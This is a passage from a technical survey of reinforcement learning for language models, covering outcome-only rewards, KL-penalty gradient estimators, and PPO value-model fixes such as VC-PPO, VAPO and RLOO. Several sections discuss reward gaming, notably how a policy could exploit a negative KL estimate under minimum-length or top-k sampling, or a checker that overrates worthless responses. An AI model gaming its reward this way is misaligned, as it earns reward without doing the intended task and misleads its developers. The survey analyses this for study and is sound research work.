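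A learner that can gather new responses faces different obstacles. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that again needs an amount of data polynomial in H, provided that some single distribution of data could cover every policy well. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which the rewards depend on d hidden numbers. A learner needs about d²/ε² responses if it sees step rewards, but a number exponential in d if it sees only their total. Since the problem has only two steps, this gap comes from the difficulty of learning the reward function from the total, not from response length.

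Chen and colleagues also show that fitting a reward model first and exploring with it afterwards can fail completely, because a wrong model can keep steering the learner toward responses that never reveal the error. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together. Preference training usually fits the reward model first, but this worst case does not show how often the problem arises there.

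### When every step must be right

The polynomial results for a fixed dataset assume that a response's quality is a sum over steps, but in a proof or a long calculation, one wrong step can ruin the whole response. Ren and Xie show that learning from final scores can then require exponentially many responses. Their example works like a combination lock with H two-way settings, and the data come from random guesses. Getting within 1/8 of the best achievable success rate takes more than 2^{H−2} responses, which is about 262,000 for 20 steps and 275 billion for 40. If the learner could see which settings were right, one response would reveal the whole combination.

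The lock example does not contradict the 2025 theorem. Its reward can be written as a sum of step rewards by giving 1 at the last step if no earlier setting was wrong, but the state must then record whether an error has occurred. Random guesses almost never reach the last step without an error, so coverage becomes exponentially bad. The lock is also harsher than most training. A reference policy that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 20 steps correctly in 36 percent of its responses.

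Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies how hard it is to tell from final results whether a particular early step was faulty. Suppose each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between a good step and a bad one. A test that sees only successes and failures then needs at least

n = (1 − ε)² / (η^{H−t} Δ²)

results, where H − t is the number of steps remaining, Δ² is the initial difference and ε is the allowed error. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million results, a test can reach back about 110 steps. With η = 0.7 it reaches about 32. Doubling the data at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

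Sampling more continuations from the same point helps little if their outcomes are correlated, because with correlation ρ, any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 for a language model on grade-school math problems, so the limit there is about two independent continuations. The decay formula matched experiments on synthetic ten-state chains, where η was known. How far back a test can reach in real reasoning depends heavily on η.

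Emadi attributes the apparent conflict with Jia and colleagues to coverage, which grows exponentially with length in this setting. The two theorems also address different problems, as one concerns earning a high total reward and the other finding a fault. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, detecting a fault 100 steps before the end takes at least about 305,000 results. But if the policy succeeds about half the time, that fault changes its chance of success by at most 0.08 percentage points, so a policy trained only on final results would lose almost no reward by keeping it. The lower bound matters most to a developer who wants the reasoning itself to be valid.

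The bound also does not apply to a model that can read the steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to examine a solution in writing, label each step and predict whether the final result was correct. They rewarded only the prediction about the final result, then tested the models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a math solution, if there is one. Training on 3,200 labeled solutions raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 63.8 to 77.7, and that of a variant built for longer reasoning from 60.3 to 85.2. A method that learned step scores from the same labels without written reasoning scored 26.7.

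Fan and colleagues support this with a theorem. If the steps determine the outcome and the model predicts outcomes well only by reasoning, its reasoning must contain information about the steps. That information could be as little as "some step is wrong", so the theorem does not guarantee that the model identifies which step is wrong. The experiments, which start from models that could already spot many errors, are better evidence on that point. On tasks where the model uses tools, average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

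### Truthful labels and learned scorers

The data bounds assume that the labels are accurate, at least on average. They bound how many responses a learner needs to do well on the labeled reward. If a reward model overrates a confident tone, the same theorems bound the data needed to find the responses it overrates, so they do not show that a flawed reward model is safe to optimize.

Even small scorer errors can make the guarantee for learned advantages uninformative. Jia and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 2H√C times the scorer's typical error, plus the optimizer's own shortfall. With H = 50 steps, C = 4 and a typical error of 0.01, the first term is 2, which is larger than any possible loss because the total reward lies between 0 and 1.

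Potential-based shaping is less strict, because Φ doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose that in the earlier response stuck at 0.7, a flawed Φ rises by 0.02 with each of ten filler steps, reaching 0.9. If a reliable checker sets the final value to 1, the reward for the last step is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the total is still 0.5. A separate model that scored each step directly and made the same error would add 0.2 for the filler, and no later reward would shrink to offset it. If Φ also scores the finished response, the policy can keep the extra reward from any overestimate there.

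The protection also applies only to the best policy, not to every stage of training. With λ at 0.95, a correction that comes long after a filler token has very little effect on that token's advantage. PPO can therefore reinforce the filler until its value model learns to predict the correction.

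## Gradient calculations for the KL penalty and the training runs that test them

Two training methods can share an objective and a best policy and still update the model differently. Each update uses an estimate of the objective's gradient, computed from a few sampled responses. One common implementation of the KL penalty gives the right value but the wrong gradient.

### Which tokens pay for a divergence

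The KL penalty is an average over responses that the policy itself writes:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_T],

where ℓ_t is the log-ratio of token t. A change in the policy's parameters affects this average in two ways. It changes the log-ratio of each response, and it changes how often the policy writes each response. Let g_t = ∇ log π(y_t | s_t), the direction in parameter space that makes token t more likely. The first effect contributes E[Σ g_t], which is zero, because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1 and raising some lowers others. The second effect is therefore the whole gradient:

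∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T)(g_1 + … + g_T)].

Multiplying this out gives a term ℓ_s g_t for every pair of positions. If s comes before t, then ℓ_s is already fixed when the policy draws token t. Since g_t averages zero given everything before it, the pair drops out. This leaves

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[Σ_t (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) g_t].

Each token pays for its own log-ratio and for all later ones. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive this formula and contrast it with the per-token losses in several open-source projects. Even when such a loss gets the gradient right at each position, it follows only

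E[Σ_t ℓ_t g_t].

Suppose the first token of a two-token response has log-ratio 0 and the second has log-ratio 2. The whole-response gradient gives both tokens a weight of 2, while the per-token gradient gives them weights of 0 and 2. Both gradients discourage the second token, but only the whole-response gradient discourages the first, which led to it.

The same holds on average. Suppose the policy and the reference policy both start with A or B with equal probability, and agree on everything after B. After A, the policy gives X a probability of 0.74 and Y 0.26, while the reference policy gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The log-ratio is 2.00 for X and −1.24 for Y, so the average divergence after A is 1.16. The whole-response gradient with respect to A's logit (the raw score behind its probability) is 0.25 × 1.16 = 0.29, while the per-token gradient with respect to that logit is zero.

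PPO puts the KL penalty in the reward, so each token's advantage includes the log-ratios of later tokens. GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss, where each token is penalized only for its own log-ratio. Moving the penalty between the reward and the loss therefore changes the granularity of the update.

### Where the per-token update settles

The per-token loss does pull X back toward the reference policy, so one might expect it to reach the same best policy by a slower route. In general it doesn't. Take the earlier problem in which the reference policy opens with A or B equally often and then succeeds 20 percent of the time after A and 80 percent after B. The per-token update credits an opening token with the reward that follows but does not charge it for the divergence needed to earn that reward. Solving for the point where each update stops gives:

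| Update | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response gradient | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Per-token gradient | 0.37 | 0.50 |

At β = 0.1, both policies succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time after either opening, but success requires a divergence of about 1.6 nats after A and only 0.2 after B. The per-token update does not account for this difference and ends with a total divergence of 0.92 nats instead of 0.69, for practically the same reward. This is optimization bias rather than gaming, because the policy's behavior changed without any benefit.

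The omitted part, Σ_t (ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) g_t, also appears in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own responses by minimizing its divergence from a teacher, with the teacher in place of π_ref and no other reward. The survey calls the per-token version a potentially useful "semi-gradient", an update that ignores part of how the objective depends on the parameters.

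The main argument for leaving out the later log-ratios is that they add noise to the gradient. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, show that the worst-case variance bound grows with T⁴ for the whole-response gradient and with T² for the per-token one. At 1,000 tokens, the bounds differ by a factor of about a million. They also ran a toy experiment that discounted later log-ratios by γ, so that γ = 0 gave the per-token update and γ = 1 the whole-response update. Variance generally rose with γ, and at γ = 1 the policy drifted instead of moving reliably toward its target. But neither result measures how noisy the gradient is in a language model, and their main language model experiments compare only token-level methods.

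Fu and colleagues also found a flaw that using the whole-response gradient would not fix. In one example, a student fell into a repetition loop and the teacher kept giving the repeated tokens high probability, because after enough repetitions, another is likely. The log-ratios in such a loop are near zero, so their sum is also small. Ordinary text usually has some positive divergence, so the whole-response gradient could even push the student toward the loop. The example shows that teacher agreement is a poor measure of quality on such text, but not that the student learned to loop because looping scored well.

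### K1 and K3

Developers usually estimate the divergence at each position from the single token that the policy sampled. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, study the two most common estimators:

K1_t = ℓ_t

K3_t = e^(−ℓ_t) − 1 + ℓ_t.

K1 and K3 both have the right average. In the example with X and Y, where the divergence after A is 1.16, K1 gives 2.00 for X and −1.24 for Y, while K3 gives 1.14 and 1.22. K3 is also never negative. Its lower variance makes it attractive, and GRPO uses it.

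When a developer adds the KL estimate to the loss and uses automatic differentiation, the resulting gradient includes how the parameters change the log-ratios of the sampled tokens, but not how they change which tokens the policy samples. For K1, this leaves only Σ g_t, which averages to zero. Every token gets a weight of 1 however far the policy has drifted, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference, and raising β only increases that noise.

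Differentiating K3 gives (1 − e^(−ℓ_t)) g_t. The term from the 1 again averages to zero. The factor e^(−ℓ_t) is π_ref/π, so weighting the policy's samples by it is equivalent on average to sampling the token from the reference policy. The result is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), with the two policies swapped. Tang and Munos call this regularization incidental, because it comes entirely from the terms that K3 adds to K1 to reduce variance.

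Tang and Munos use "reverse KL" to mean KL(π_ref‖π), while Shah and colleagues use it to mean KL(π‖π_ref). So when Tang and Munos find that K3 as a loss minimizes reverse KL, and Shah and colleagues find that it gives a biased gradient for reverse KL, they are reporting the same finding.

KL(π‖π_ref) is large when the policy writes text that the reference policy would not, and KL(π_ref‖π) is large when the policy neglects text that the reference policy would write. Near the reference policy the two are almost equal, but they can lead to different optima. For a single choice with a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), the best policy is

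π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y)),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy is correct 20 percent of the time and β is 0.05. This formula leaves wrong responses with 4 percent of the probability. The exponential formula for KL(π‖π_ref) leaves them with about 8 parts in a billion.

In text generation, the K3 loss compares next-token distributions after prefixes generated by the policy, but KL(π_ref‖π) over whole responses requires prefixes from the reference policy. Tang and Munos conclude that the gradient of the K3 loss is not even a partial gradient of any existing whole-response divergence.

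### Tang and Munos at low and high divergence

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a choice among 100 options, where they could calculate the exact result. With four samples per update, K1 as a loss increased the divergence over time because its noise moved the parameters randomly. K3 as a loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient. When they added a reward, training with K3 as a loss converged to the optimum for KL(π_ref‖π).

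They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set, rewarding answers that matched the reference answer. For each run they plotted training reward against KL(π‖π_ref). K1 as a loss had a higher divergence at a given reward than the others. In the plotted comparison, which used β = 0.001, K3 as a loss and the correct gradient formula gave similar curves. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference policy that the direction of the divergence hardly mattered.

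In a harder test, distillation, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing KL(π‖π_ref), with the larger model as π_ref. The K3 loss barely reduced this KL. A per-token loss with the correct gradient at each position reduced it, and the whole-response gradient reduced it faster. Lowering the variance by dropping the log-ratios before each token and by subtracting the average log-ratio of the other sampled responses sped this up further.

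That experiment separates direction from granularity, because the two correct updates differ only in whether a token is penalized for later divergence. It also measures the quantity that training was supposed to minimize, so it is good evidence of optimization bias in the per-token loss. It has no separate reward, so it cannot show whether that bias affects how a policy exploits a reward.

### Shah and colleagues' four placements

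Shah and colleagues compared K1 and K3, each placed in the reward or in the loss. Their toy model generates strings of zeros and ones, and the probability of the next 1 depends on how many 1s came before. It has only two parameters, so they could calculate the exact gradient. Over 200 trials of 1,000 strings, only K1 in the reward had low bias, and K3 in the reward had the most.

The table below compares the placements in the X and Y example by the average gradient of each penalty with respect to X's logit. A positive number means training pulls the policy back toward the reference policy, which gives X a probability of 0.10. The last column gives the outcome when Shah and colleagues trained language models.

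| Placement | Average gradient at one token | Policy gives X 0.74 | Policy gives X 0.99 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.62 | 0.07 | stable |
| K1 in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in loss | ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.64 | 0.89 | stable |
| K3 in reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | −0.02 | −0.82 | collapse |

Putting K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference policy. When the policy gives X a probability of 0.99, the K3 penalty is about 1.4 for writing X and 84.5 for writing Y, the token that the reference policy prefers. The policy then learns to avoid Y, and the divergence grows. The average penalty also rises, so the optimizer is worsening its own objective rather than gaming the penalty. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to high bias and variance.

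The main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each run sampled five responses per prompt, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and each response's advantage was its reward minus the mean reward of the other four. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, while Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1.

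Of the two stable placements, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss for both models. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored an average of 6.21 percent higher with K1 in the reward on two mathematics tests, and 19.06 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.94 percent) than in the sciences (3.65 percent). These are relative gains, so a 19 percent gain would raise a score of 40 to about 48.

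A follow-up at β = 0.1 used the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient for either estimator. With K3, the two errors in the table cancel because −0.82 plus 0.89 gives the correct 0.07. After 150 steps, all three placements with a correct gradient outperformed K3 in the loss, so the gain did not depend on choosing K1 over K3.

Shah and colleagues also trained asynchronously, with older copies of the policy generating the responses while training continued. None of the four placements gives an exact gradient in this setting. On an arithmetic game where runs without a penalty became unstable, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still kept training stable, but the other two placements did not.

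*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also reports instability with K1 as a loss, in diffusion models, which generate text by refining many positions at once. The KL estimate fell below zero and the gradient grew out of control. Training was smooth with K2, which is half the square of the log-ratio ℓ. K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient, ℓ times the gradient of the log-probability, is correct.

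### Why the two papers differ

Tang and Munos attribute the similar curves in their mathematics runs to the policy's low divergence from the reference policy. But Shah and colleagues found a clear difference with a β fifty times as large, which should have kept the policy even closer to the reference.

A more likely explanation is that Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal divergence, while Shah and colleagues compared test scores at equal β. Two methods can trace the same curve of reward against divergence and still stop at different points on it for the same β. Among the stable placements, Shah and colleagues found that a lower β gave better performance, so a placement that restrained the policy less at a given β could score higher for that reason alone. They did find that KL(π_ref‖π) stayed lower with K3 in the loss, but K3 in the loss minimizes that same divergence, so the finding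 neither confirms nor rules out this explanation. They say that it does not directly explain the difference in performance.

Adjusting β until each run reached the same divergence would test this explanation. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes a similar method from the first work on training language models from human preferences. A controller raised β when the divergence was above a target and lowered β when the divergence was below it, by at most 2 percent per update. Runs with different random seeds then ended at the same divergence, which made them comparable.

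Shah and colleagues' comparison also changes two things at once. Moving from K3 in the loss to K1 in the reward reverses the direction of the divergence and penalizes each token for divergence at later tokens. K2 in the loss would have changed only the direction, but they did not test K2. Their gains therefore support using the correct gradient for the whole response, but do not show how much of the benefit comes from granularity.

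### Token-level and response-level updates in 2026

Putting K1 in the reward causes a new problem in GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct and their penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Every advantage would be zero without the penalties. Subtracting them from a reward of 1 gives rewards from 0.99 to 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.011, so the advantages run from 1.34 to −1.34, about as large as if some responses had been correct and others incorrect.

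Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze this in general in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. They show that for a reward of 0 or 1 and a success probability p, GRPO's normalized advantage follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The normalization therefore rescales anything inside the reward by an amount that depends on the prompt. Their method calculates the advantage from the checker's reward alone, then subtracts β(ℓ_t + … + ℓ_T) at each token, which restores the whole-response penalty without a value model. In their main large-model experiment on mathematics, this method solved a larger share of problems in at least one of 16 attempts than the usual penalty in the loss did. The policy also drifted less and kept more variety in its choices.

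*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) derives the same two gradients but makes the opposite recommendation, arguing for the per-token gradient when reasoning is long and rewards are reliable. The evidence comes from training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty, averaged 10.6 percent over seven tests, while GRPO averaged 31.2 percent. GRPO with a reference policy that slowly follows the trained policy, as WARP's does, averaged 34.8 percent. However, WARP and GRPO differ in more than the penalty, and no run changed the granularity alone.

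Zhang and Ba's other results show that computing a penalty's gradient correctly does not guarantee that the penalty is the best one to use. They built per-token estimators for both directions of the divergence, computing it exactly over the most likely tokens and sampling the rest, so that each estimator had the correct gradient at its position. Penalizing the divergence of the policy from the reference policy gave an average of 36.4 percent, and the swapped direction gave 42.3 percent. Adding a term that moves probability away from the policy's most likely tokens raised the first figure to 42.5 percent, so the benefit of the swapped direction may have come from keeping the policy's choices varied.

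*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) studies updates whose reference policy is the sampler, the copy of the policy that wrote the responses. A response-level update reweights whole responses by their rewards, while a token-level update reweights each token by the sampler's advantage. Zhang proves that the product of the token-level targets equals the response-level target only if the rescaling factors along a response have the same product for every response.

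The example with openings A and B shows how large the difference can be. If the reference policy is the sampler and β = 0.1, the response-level target gives A a probability of 0.20, while the token-level target gives it 0.002. The sampler's success rates after A and B differ by 0.6. Dividing that gap by β gives 6, so the token-level target multiplies the odds against A by e⁶, or about 400. But the new policy succeeds almost every time after either opening, so the token-level update lowers A's probability because of mistakes the new policy would no longer make. Replacing the sampler's advantages with V*, the best achievable value of each prefix, recovers the response-level target. Zhang's paper is theoretical and leaves large-scale tests to future work.

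### When the penalty pays out

The reinforcement learning runs in these papers rewarded results that a program could check and mostly measured success by the same kind of check, so the results can't show whether a policy exploited the checker. Shah and colleagues tested models on science questions, which could reveal lost abilities but not gaming on the mathematics problems. None of the papers compared penalty placements under a learned reward model using an independent measure of quality.

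A policy can also game the penalty itself. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL, its open-source training library, explains that PPO receives the score minus β times the estimated divergence, so a negative estimate adds to the reward. A single response can have a negative K1 total by chance, but the average cannot stay below zero if the text is sampled from the policy whose probabilities are used in the formula.

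Some generation settings break that condition. Suppose a developer sets a minimum length of 50 tokens, so the software blocks the end token until then, but calculates log-ratios from the policy's unmodified probabilities. The reference policy gives the end token a probability of 0.10 at each position. If the policy raises this to 0.99 and lowers the other tokens' probabilities proportionally, each token it generates before the minimum has a log-ratio of log(0.01/0.90) = −4.5. Over 50 tokens, the log-ratios sum to −225, so at β = 0.05 the penalty term adds 11.25 to the reward, whereas a correct result might add only 1.

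The FAQ describes the policy as lowering the end token's probability, but the policy must raise it to gain the reward. The policy can exploit top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens, in a similar way. It can spread probability over tokens that the software will never choose, which lowers the recorded probability of those it does choose.

This would be specification gaming in the strict sense. Hugging Face warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the intended task. But the FAQ reports no measured run, and the calculation above shows only what the objective would reward, not that PPO would learn to exploit it. The cause is a mismatch between the policy that generates the text and the policy that the formula scores. The reward comes from the summed log-ratio, so it is the same whether a developer applies the penalty per token or over the whole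 response.

The recommended fix is to sample from the full distribution, with no minimum length and no top-k or top-p cutoff. Recording the probabilities the software used for sampling would also remove the unintended reward. So would calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary, because the result can't be negative. K3 can't be negative either, but using it in the reward leads to the collapse that Shah and colleagues saw.

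The forum post *Unstable PPO training* gives an example of this warning sign, a KL estimate of −5,529.82. TRL listed incorrect generation settings as one possible cause. At β = 0.05, that estimate would add 276 to the reward. In the same run, the average probability ratio between the updated policy and the one that wrote the text exceeded 10¹⁵, and some logged values were no longer valid numbers. The user never established the cause, so a numerical failure is at least as plausible as a policy that learned to raise its reward by making the KL estimate negative.

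### Training with β = 0

Many recent runs avoid these problems by setting β to zero. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0.

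Whether a KL penalty helps depends on the setting. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run without a penalty did best. Their asynchronous runs, however, became unstable without one. Zhang and Ba also needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they updated all of a model's parameters.

In long tasks with many tool calls, the more pressing problem is often the gap between the policy under training and the copy that generated the text. Lambert says that TMax's instabilities increased beyond ten turns and did not occur below five. Newer methods therefore leave a token out of the update when the two copies assign it probabilities that differ too much, and let the policy drift from its starting point.

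Setting β to zero removes less protection against gaming than it may seem. If a checker wrongly gives full marks to a worthless response, even at β = 0.05 the best policy overwhelmingly favors that response over an equally worthless one that scores zero. A penalty of that strength can slow the policy's progress toward the exploit, but it would not remove the incentive to use it.

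## PPO experiments on per-token values and advantages

Setting β to zero removes the KL penalty, but PPO still needs a value for every token and must derive those values from a score given only at the end token. Early PPO code for language models handled one resulting problem with a simple rule. Another problem was most harmful once responses grew to thousands of tokens.

### Responses without an end token

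*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reproduces OpenAI's 2020 work on training models to summarize Reddit posts from human preferences. The reward model is trained only on its output at the end token. It also outputs a number at every other position, but those numbers are not trained to mean anything, so a response without an end token has no valid score.

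The code always samples 53 tokens, discards whatever follows the first end token, and gives a fixed score of −1 to any response without one. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's original code did the same, because its summaries always ended within the limit. They add that the rule encourages concise responses.

Giving a response −1 for a missing end token penalizes it only if the finished response would have scored above −1. The reward model's scores are shifted so that human-written summaries average 0. In one example, a summary written before reinforcement learning scored −3.4, so leaving off the end token would have raised its reward to −1. The PPO-trained model's summary of the same post scored 2.9, so leaving off the end token would have lowered its reward. Ivison and colleagues gave truncated responses −10, which makes this problem much less likely. The problem did no visible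 harm in the summarization runs, where the final models always learned to end their summaries.

### A value model that starts too low

PPO developers usually initialize the value model as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions at earlier positions are the reward model's meaningless outputs there. Huang and colleagues found that these outputs are almost always negative. In one summary, the output was −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 at the last word and 0.65 at the end token. Huang and colleagues still considered the copy a useful starting point, and PPO generally worked on their short summaries.

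The same head start caused training on long reasoning to collapse. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. Their checker scored only the final result, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. At the start of training, responses became much shorter and test accuracy fell. Because the checker's scores did not depend on length, the team examined the advantages and found that they were more inflated for earlier tokens.

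The inflation arises because PPO computes advantages as a weighted sum of changes in the forecast. If the forecast starts too low and climbs toward the true value, almost every token seems to improve the response. An invented example shows how this can shorten responses. Suppose that at every point in a 1,000-token response, the chance of a correct result is 50%, so the right forecast is always 0, but the copied value model starts at −5 and climbs steadily to 0. Suppose also that stopping early always gives a wrong result, which scores −1.

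| Position | Forecast | Advantage of continuing | Advantage of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 400 | −3.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 700 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 900 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

With an accurate forecast, continuing would have an average advantage of 0 and stopping an advantage of −1 at every position. With the copied value model, stopping has the higher advantage for most of the response. Stopping at token 100 gives a wrong result but still scores above the forecast of −4.5, while continuing only leads to another forecast that is nearly as low.

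This is optimization bias rather than gaming, because the policy gave up correct results, and with them reward.

The remedy, value pretraining, holds the policy fixed while the value model learns to predict the scores the policy's responses receive. With this change, responses no longer collapsed. Accuracy was 20.6 percent with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 percent with 100 and 25.1 percent with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the 150-step version overfitted.

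### How far back the final reward reaches

Even a well-initialized value model has trouble learning from a distant reward. PPO trains it toward a target that uses the same weights as the advantage. With λ = 0.95, the final reward reaches a token 200 tokens earlier with a weight of 0.95^200, or about 0.00004, so that token's target consists almost entirely of the value model's own predictions at later tokens. The final reward can still spread backwards over repeated updates, but each update carries it only about 20 tokens, and a reasoning response can be thousands of tokens long.

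Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the value model's target, so that the model learns directly from the final reward at every position, and kept a lower λ for the policy's advantages to limit noise. They argue that any value function can be used this way without biasing the policy's update. Their algebra supports this only for the value estimate that PPO subtracts at the token itself. When the policy's λ is below 1, value estimates at later positions also enter the advantage, and errors in those estimates shortened the responses.

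The full method, VC-PPO, combines value pretraining with the two separate λ settings. The results below show the share of single attempts that solved problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with value pretraining alone | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

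In the 8,000-token setting, the score rose from 5.6 to 41.9, a very large gain. The paper's headline is a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but the 49.0 comes from a run with twice the context. With the longer context, VC-PPO beat GRPO on AIME (48.8 to 38.9) but scored slightly lower on graduate-level science questions (48.8 to 49.4).

The 29.4 is harder to interpret because the paper reports the same AIME scores, for single attempts and for 32 attempts, for a run with λ = 1 in both the policy and the value model. If the two entries describe one run, that run removed the separation by raising the policy's λ to 1 and keeping the value model's λ at 1. The result would then show that the policy benefits from a lower λ, but would not test whether the fading reward harms the value model.

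A follow-up from the same company gives some further support. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both remedies and made the policy's λ depend on the response's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l).

This gives a λ of 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens and 0.9975 for one of 8,000. The number of later tokens that substantially affect an advantage is then about 5 percent of the response length. For the 8,000-token response, that is about 400 tokens, compared with 20 for a fixed λ of 0.95.

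VAPO also changed how the loss weights tokens and let unlikely tokens gain probability faster before clipping. It sampled 16 responses per prompt and added a loss that directly imitates correct responses. On the 2024 AIME, the full system scored 60 and plain PPO 5. Removing one component at a time gave these scores:

| Removed component | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate λ for policy and value model | 33 |
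| Length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Token-weighted loss | 53 |
| Imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Repeated sampling per prompt | 55 |

The two repairs from VC-PPO matter most. Without value pretraining, the run collapsed in the same way as plain PPO, whose policy ended up stating results without reasoning. The smallest differences deserve less weight because *VAPO* reports repeated runs only for the full system, which scored 60 to 61 in three of them.

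Neither ByteDance paper measured gaming. Both trained on a check of the final result and evaluated with the same kind of check. Yuan and colleagues set β to zero because they believed that a policy cannot exploit a rule-based checker the way it exploits a reward model, but they did not test this. *VAPO* treats growing response length as a sign of better performance but does not independently measure the quality of the extra reasoning.

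### The case for treating the response as one action

Developers could avoid the trouble with per-token values by not using them, as *Back to Basics* argued in 2024, before the ByteDance work. The paper argues that treating the whole response as one action loses nothing, since the reward model scores only finished responses. It also argues that language models have little need for a value model. Value models make updates less noisy but add some bias, which is a good trade for a policy that starts from random behavior. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less noisy to begin with.

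The alternative is REINFORCE, an old algorithm that multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by its reward minus a baseline. The leave-one-out version, RLOO, samples k responses to a prompt and uses the other responses as the baseline:

A_i = R_i − mean of the other k − 1 rewards.

For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1 for the first response and −0.33 for each of the other three. GRPO's advantages, 1.73 and −0.58, are in the same proportion. Here R_i also includes the KL penalty for the whole response.

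The experiments trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B to hold helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human-written ones, and the conversational responses with those that annotators had preferred. The methods tested include a per-token policy gradient, which is PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping. It learns a baseline for every token but never replaces the actual reward with a value predicted at a later token.

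| Method | Summaries: win rate | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Per-token policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The table supports the paper's conclusion that modeling partial responses is unnecessary, but it does not show that per-token treatment held PPO back. Switching from the per-token policy gradient to REINFORCE gains only 0.3 to 3 points, which fits the theory, since the two methods have the same expected gradient. Switching from PPO to the per-token policy gradient gains more, 3 to 20 points. Removing clipping made little difference in separate tests, so most of this larger gain probably comes from no longer relying on later value estimates. PPO's reward also rose with λ in a direct test at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, which supports this explanation.

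Response lengths also fit this explanation. In the Llama dialogue runs, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the per-token policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO. PPO's short responses resemble the collapse at ByteDance, but these runs used a learned reward model. The cause was not investigated.

*Back to Basics* states that it did not study over-optimization. It measured both reward and GPT-4 win rates, which would be enough to detect it, and the two mostly ranked the methods alike. But it reported win rates only at the checkpoint with the highest reward, so its results don't show whether quality had started to fall while reward was still rising.

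The ByteDance results seem to contradict the finding that λ = 1 is best. With a pretrained value model, Yuan and colleagues got 41.3 percent on AIME with the policy's λ at 0.95, 41.9 percent at 0.99 and 29.4 percent at 1. The most likely explanation is that the best λ depends on how accurate the value model is. Relying on its predictions hurts unless they are accurate, in which case it helps, particularly in long responses, where a single final score is a noisy measure of any one token's contribution.

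### Value models that see other attempts

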